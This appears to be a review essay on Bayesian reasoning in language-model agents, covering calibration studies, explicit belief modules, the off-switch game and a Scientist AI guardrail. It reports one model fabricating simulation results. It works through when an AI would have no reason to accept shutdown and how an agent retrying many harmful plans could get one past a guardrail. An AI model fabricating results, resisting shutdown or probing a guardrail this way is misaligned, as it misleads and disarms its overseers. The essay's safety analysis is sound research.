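*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can apply Bayes' rule. The tests used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the probability of every result for every class, chose experiments one at a time, and after each result stated how probable each class was. By the end, models that had to answer without reasoning first gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian agent did.

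With reasoning switched on, recent open models came close to the exact probabilities, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and did as well as the Bayesian agent.

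These results weaken the case for building a special belief module, at least when someone has already specified the probabilities. The test gave the models a complete description of the world, so they only had to do the calculation. An agent in an office or a hospital also has to decide what the possible states are and how likely each observation would be, and correct arithmetic would not fix a mistake in either.

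Accurate probabilities also do not guarantee good predictions. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but not reliably better at predicting what would happen next. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adds that models can revise beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way during games with hidden information, but get worse at it as the game goes on.

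Filbry and colleagues also found that models' probability estimates often conflict across separate conversations, which matters for agents that work over many sessions. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% and at least 95% with critics. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers conflicted in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of question. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers conflicted in 10% of cases and Gemma's in one case out of 30. For this reason, the researchers still recommend that agents carry a written belief, which people could also inspect, from one conversation to the next.

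### Acting on stated confidence

An agent can have a sensible belief and ignore it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models hard questions and told them the scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. A model that is correct with probability c should answer only if

c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

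A model should be at least 91% sure before answering when λ = 10, the same ratio as between the two doors in the tiger problem, and 99% sure when λ = 100. But the models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. A few lines of code outside the model therefore recovered most of the loss, though declining every question would have scored zero. If GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had been accurate, the formula would not have left it with an average loss, so the model was overconfident and had also failed to account for risk.

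Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested twelve models on questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, and in 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market data. In a related test, a panel of invented figures had about the same effect as a real one. The probabilities themselves barely changed.

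The 54.0% commitment rate with the full panel is less alarming than it sounds, because Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment, even 50%. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate is 7.5%. The models also differed greatly: four never committed with any panel, and three committed regardless of the panel. A more useful result for designers comes from the test in which models first had to label each question as predictable or unpredictable. They chose unpredictable 90% of the time, and then committed on only 0.4% of those questions.

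Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the gap between belief and action inside a model. They used probes to estimate what gpt-oss-20b, an open model, represented about its position in a small maze, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. This let them split the expected loss from each action into two parts:

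- the loss compared with the best action under the estimated belief
- the further loss because that belief was uncertain

Reasoning reduced the first part from 0.467 to 0.268 and raised the second from 0.214 to 0.314, so the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs looked less certain. Some of that uncertainty may come from the probe, because the model could see the whole maze. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. These cases are clearer evidence of a mismatch between beliefs and actions because they don't depend on the probe.

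### Agents with an explicit belief

One remedy is to take the belief out of the language model. Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, built a robot planner that uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to judge what the robot knows. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates a request, such as clearing out a drawer, into a logical goal.
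2. The vision-language model examines the robot's camera images and marks each relevant fact as true, false or unknown.
3. A conventional planning program finds a sequence of actions after which the robot would know that the goal is met. If a fact is unknown, the plan can include an action to find it out, such as opening the drawer.
4. The robot carries out the plan, updates the facts after each action, and plans again if the result differs from what the plan assumed.

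The planner relies on several simplifying assumptions. Its model assumes that an action either changes the world or provides information, never both, that observations are always correct, and that facts stay the same unless the robot changes them. People write the list of actions and their effects in advance. The planner also assumes that it can choose what it will find, so it may plan as if the drawer were empty and replan if it is not. FF-Replan's second version made the same optimistic assumption, which does little harm with drawers but would be dangerous beside the open stairwell.

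Zhao and colleagues compared their planner with several baselines in a simulation built from real photographs, with ten runs per task.

| Task | Planner with a belief | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Move cups that are in plain view | 100% | 100% |
| Find and remove whatever is in a drawer | 80% | 10% |
| Weigh sealed boxes and discard the empty ones | 70% | 0% |

The baselines could use the history of observations, so they did not fail for lack of a record. However, they planned with a language or vision-language model, while the new system used a search program. Because the comparison changed both the belief and the planner, it cannot show which mattered more. Zhao and colleagues also ran their system on a real robot that looked into cups from above to find the empty ones, but only as a demonstration.

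A fact marked "unknown" could have a probability of 1% or 99%. The planner therefore cannot choose to open the most likely drawer first, or to skip a drawer because it is very likely empty.

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) compares a belief with a plain history more cleanly. Each model played the same five kinds of game in two ways. In one, it saw everything that had happened. In the other, it wrote down its current belief in words after each step and chose its next action from that text alone. The models usually did worse when they relied on the written belief, with success rates falling by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

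An exact belief would have lost nothing, but these contained mistakes. One model wrongly concluded that a secret code could not repeat a digit, and others recorded events that had not happened. A model that has only its last belief carries such an error forward, because it cannot go back to the full history to correct it. The beliefs were much shorter than the history, however, at between 21% and 52% of its length after 20 steps. In a programming task, Lidayan and colleagues used training that rewarded beliefs from which a reader could reconstruct past information, and this reduced the shortfall from 21% to 8%.

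With more training, an agent that keeps an explicit belief can outperform one that doesn't. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to maintain a list of claims about the world, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to choose actions based on that list. In three kinds of text adventure, the pair succeeded 72.8% of the time when both models started from Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 58.3% for a single model trained to act directly. When the models started from Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%, but the pair did worse than the single model on cooking tasks, succeeding 69.0% of the time against 75.5%.

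Some of the advantage may come from the extra teaching the belief model received. It first learned from examples written by a stronger model, and during training another model checked its claims against the true state of the game. The single model learned only from whether it had succeeded. A designer can check a model's claims much more easily in a game, where the true state is recorded, than in an office.

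Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by leaving the language models untrained and writing accurate beliefs by hand. An agent looking for a mug could ask where the mug might be and receive a list of places with probabilities. Agents with this list did consistently better than agents that could ask only what they had already seen, so the benefit did not come only from better memory. But the list also included knowledge of where the game could put each object. In one task, the game had put an egg in a rubbish bin. Without the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of time searching more sensible places. With the list, which ruled out most of those places, it finished in time.

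When some places were likelier than others, agents that knew the probabilities found objects faster than agents that knew only which places were possible, though both found about as many in the end. With five possible places and the distribution Kumar and colleagues used, an agent needs two searches on average if it starts with the likeliest place, and three if it searches in random order.

Explicit beliefs helped Sonnet little in two of the three games, because it already did well in them. They helped substantially in the third, where Sonnet had to navigate a grid it could only partly see. An explicit belief therefore seems most useful when the task is hard for the model, so a module worth building for one model may be unnecessary for its successor.

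A language model that succeeds on average may still treat equivalent situations differently. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that two histories can justify the same belief but lead the model to different actions because the wording differs. The paper proposes a separate program that computes the belief, so that the model chooses its action from the belief alone. It proves that the combined system acts as a policy on beliefs, as POMDP theory requires. This makes the agent consistent, but the model could still choose the wrong action for a given belief, as GPT-5-mini did when it answered questions it should have declined.

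### Uncertainty about the goal

All these agents know what they are supposed to achieve. But a designer may state the goal wrongly, and an agent that is certain of a wrong goal has no reason to let anyone stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is.

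Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which. The robot's options are worth

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The extra 4 points are the value of the person's information. A robot that replaces its uncertainty with the average treats the action as certainly worth 4. It predicts that the person will approve, so it calculates that deferring is also worth 4 and that leaving the switch alone gains nothing. If deferring takes any time or effort, the robot will act at once. This use of certainty equivalence removes the robot's reason to accept correction.

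In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, the gain from deferring to a fully informed and rational person is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, but it can be small, and people make mistakes. The table shows the example with different probabilities of harm. Its last column shows how often the person could make the wrong decision before the robot would do better to act on its own.

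| Probability of harm | Act at once | Defer | Gain from deferring | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2.0% |

The robot therefore defers less as it becomes more confident. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, because a robot that understands what people want better than they can express it would do harm by obeying every mistaken order.

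*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) objects that the confidence may not be justified. The robot defers only because it thinks the person's decision carries information about the goal, and that depends on its prior and its model of possible goals. A programming mistake in either can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose the programmers left out the possibility of harm, so that the robot believes the action is worth either +10 or +5. A rational person would then never press the switch. If someone presses it, the robot must conclude that the person made a mistake, and it has no reason to obey.

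One reply, from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), is that designers should give some probability to every possible preference. This helps because Bayes' rule can raise a small probability but not a probability of zero, though it may not help quickly. If the robot initially gives harm a probability of one in a million and thinks people press the switch wrongly 1% of the time, one press raises the probability only to about one in 10,000, so the robot still expects almost 10 points from acting. Three presses would raise it to about 49%, enough to make the robot stop, but only if the robot treats them as independent, which would be a mistake if the same mistaken person made all three.

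Another reply is to have the robot look for signs that its model is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that infers an imperfect person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order, but performs worse if it has the wrong idea of what the person cares about. They suggested that robots try to detect this error and lean towards obedience. A robot that keeps receiving orders its model cannot explain would then rely less on its model.

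Carey preferred a shutdown command that works as long as one small, carefully checked part of the system works, even if the prior and the list of goals are wrong. I find this the most convincing answer for the off switch itself. The uncertainty in Hadfield-Menell's game gives a robot a good reason to consult people, but that reason is least dependable when the robot's model is wrong, which is when a safety device is most needed.

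*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) adds state uncertainty to the game by letting the robot and the person see different things. Even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot act without giving the person a chance to stop it, because the person might switch it off for lack of information that only the robot has.

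### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that has no goals to be wrong about. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions instead of acting in the world. One part generates theories that might explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

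The sum includes every theory, weighted by its probability given the data. Bengio and colleagues want this explicit uncertainty to prevent the overconfidence that comes from settling on one explanation. They suggest using the system for scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI agent's dangerous actions.

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts that a proposed action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory has a probability of 10% and predicts a 30% chance. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 1% would allow this one if it used only the likelier theory. It would block the action if it weighted both predictions by the theories' probabilities, because the average risk is about 3.1%.

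Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out a more cautious version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the risk of harm it predicts, then reports the risk predicted by the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the guardrail reports a risk of 30%. If the true theory is the most probable, this figure cannot be too low. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no higher, so it must predict at least as much risk. Unlike a pure worst-case rule, this method usually ignores far-fetched theories, because their products are tiny.

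The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, which is the assumption Carey warned about. It also requires enough data to make that theory the most probable, and a definition of harm that the system can apply.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the proposal. The experiments by Filbry and colleagues are encouraging on a small scale because they show that an existing language model with access to code can compute the probabilities of eight hypotheses when no formula gives them. But the researchers supplied the hypotheses, while a Scientist AI would have to invent its own.

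The number of possible theories grows extremely fast with the number of variables. For ten variables, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways for some to cause others without forming a loop, and for 20 there are about 2 × 10⁷². Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their probability rather than list them all, so that most of the computation happens in advance. They expect more computation to bring the network closer to the exact answer. However, Kwisthout and van Rooij's objection to approximation also applies here, so someone would have to show that the questions put to a guardrail are among the easier ones.

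A guardrail also has to withstand an agent that is looking for a way past it. Suppose its approximation leads it to wrongly approve one harmful plan in 10,000, and the errors are independent. That may be good enough if the agent only proposes harmful plans by accident, but an agent that tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Making the errors ten times rarer reduces that chance to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the agent tries ten times as many plans.
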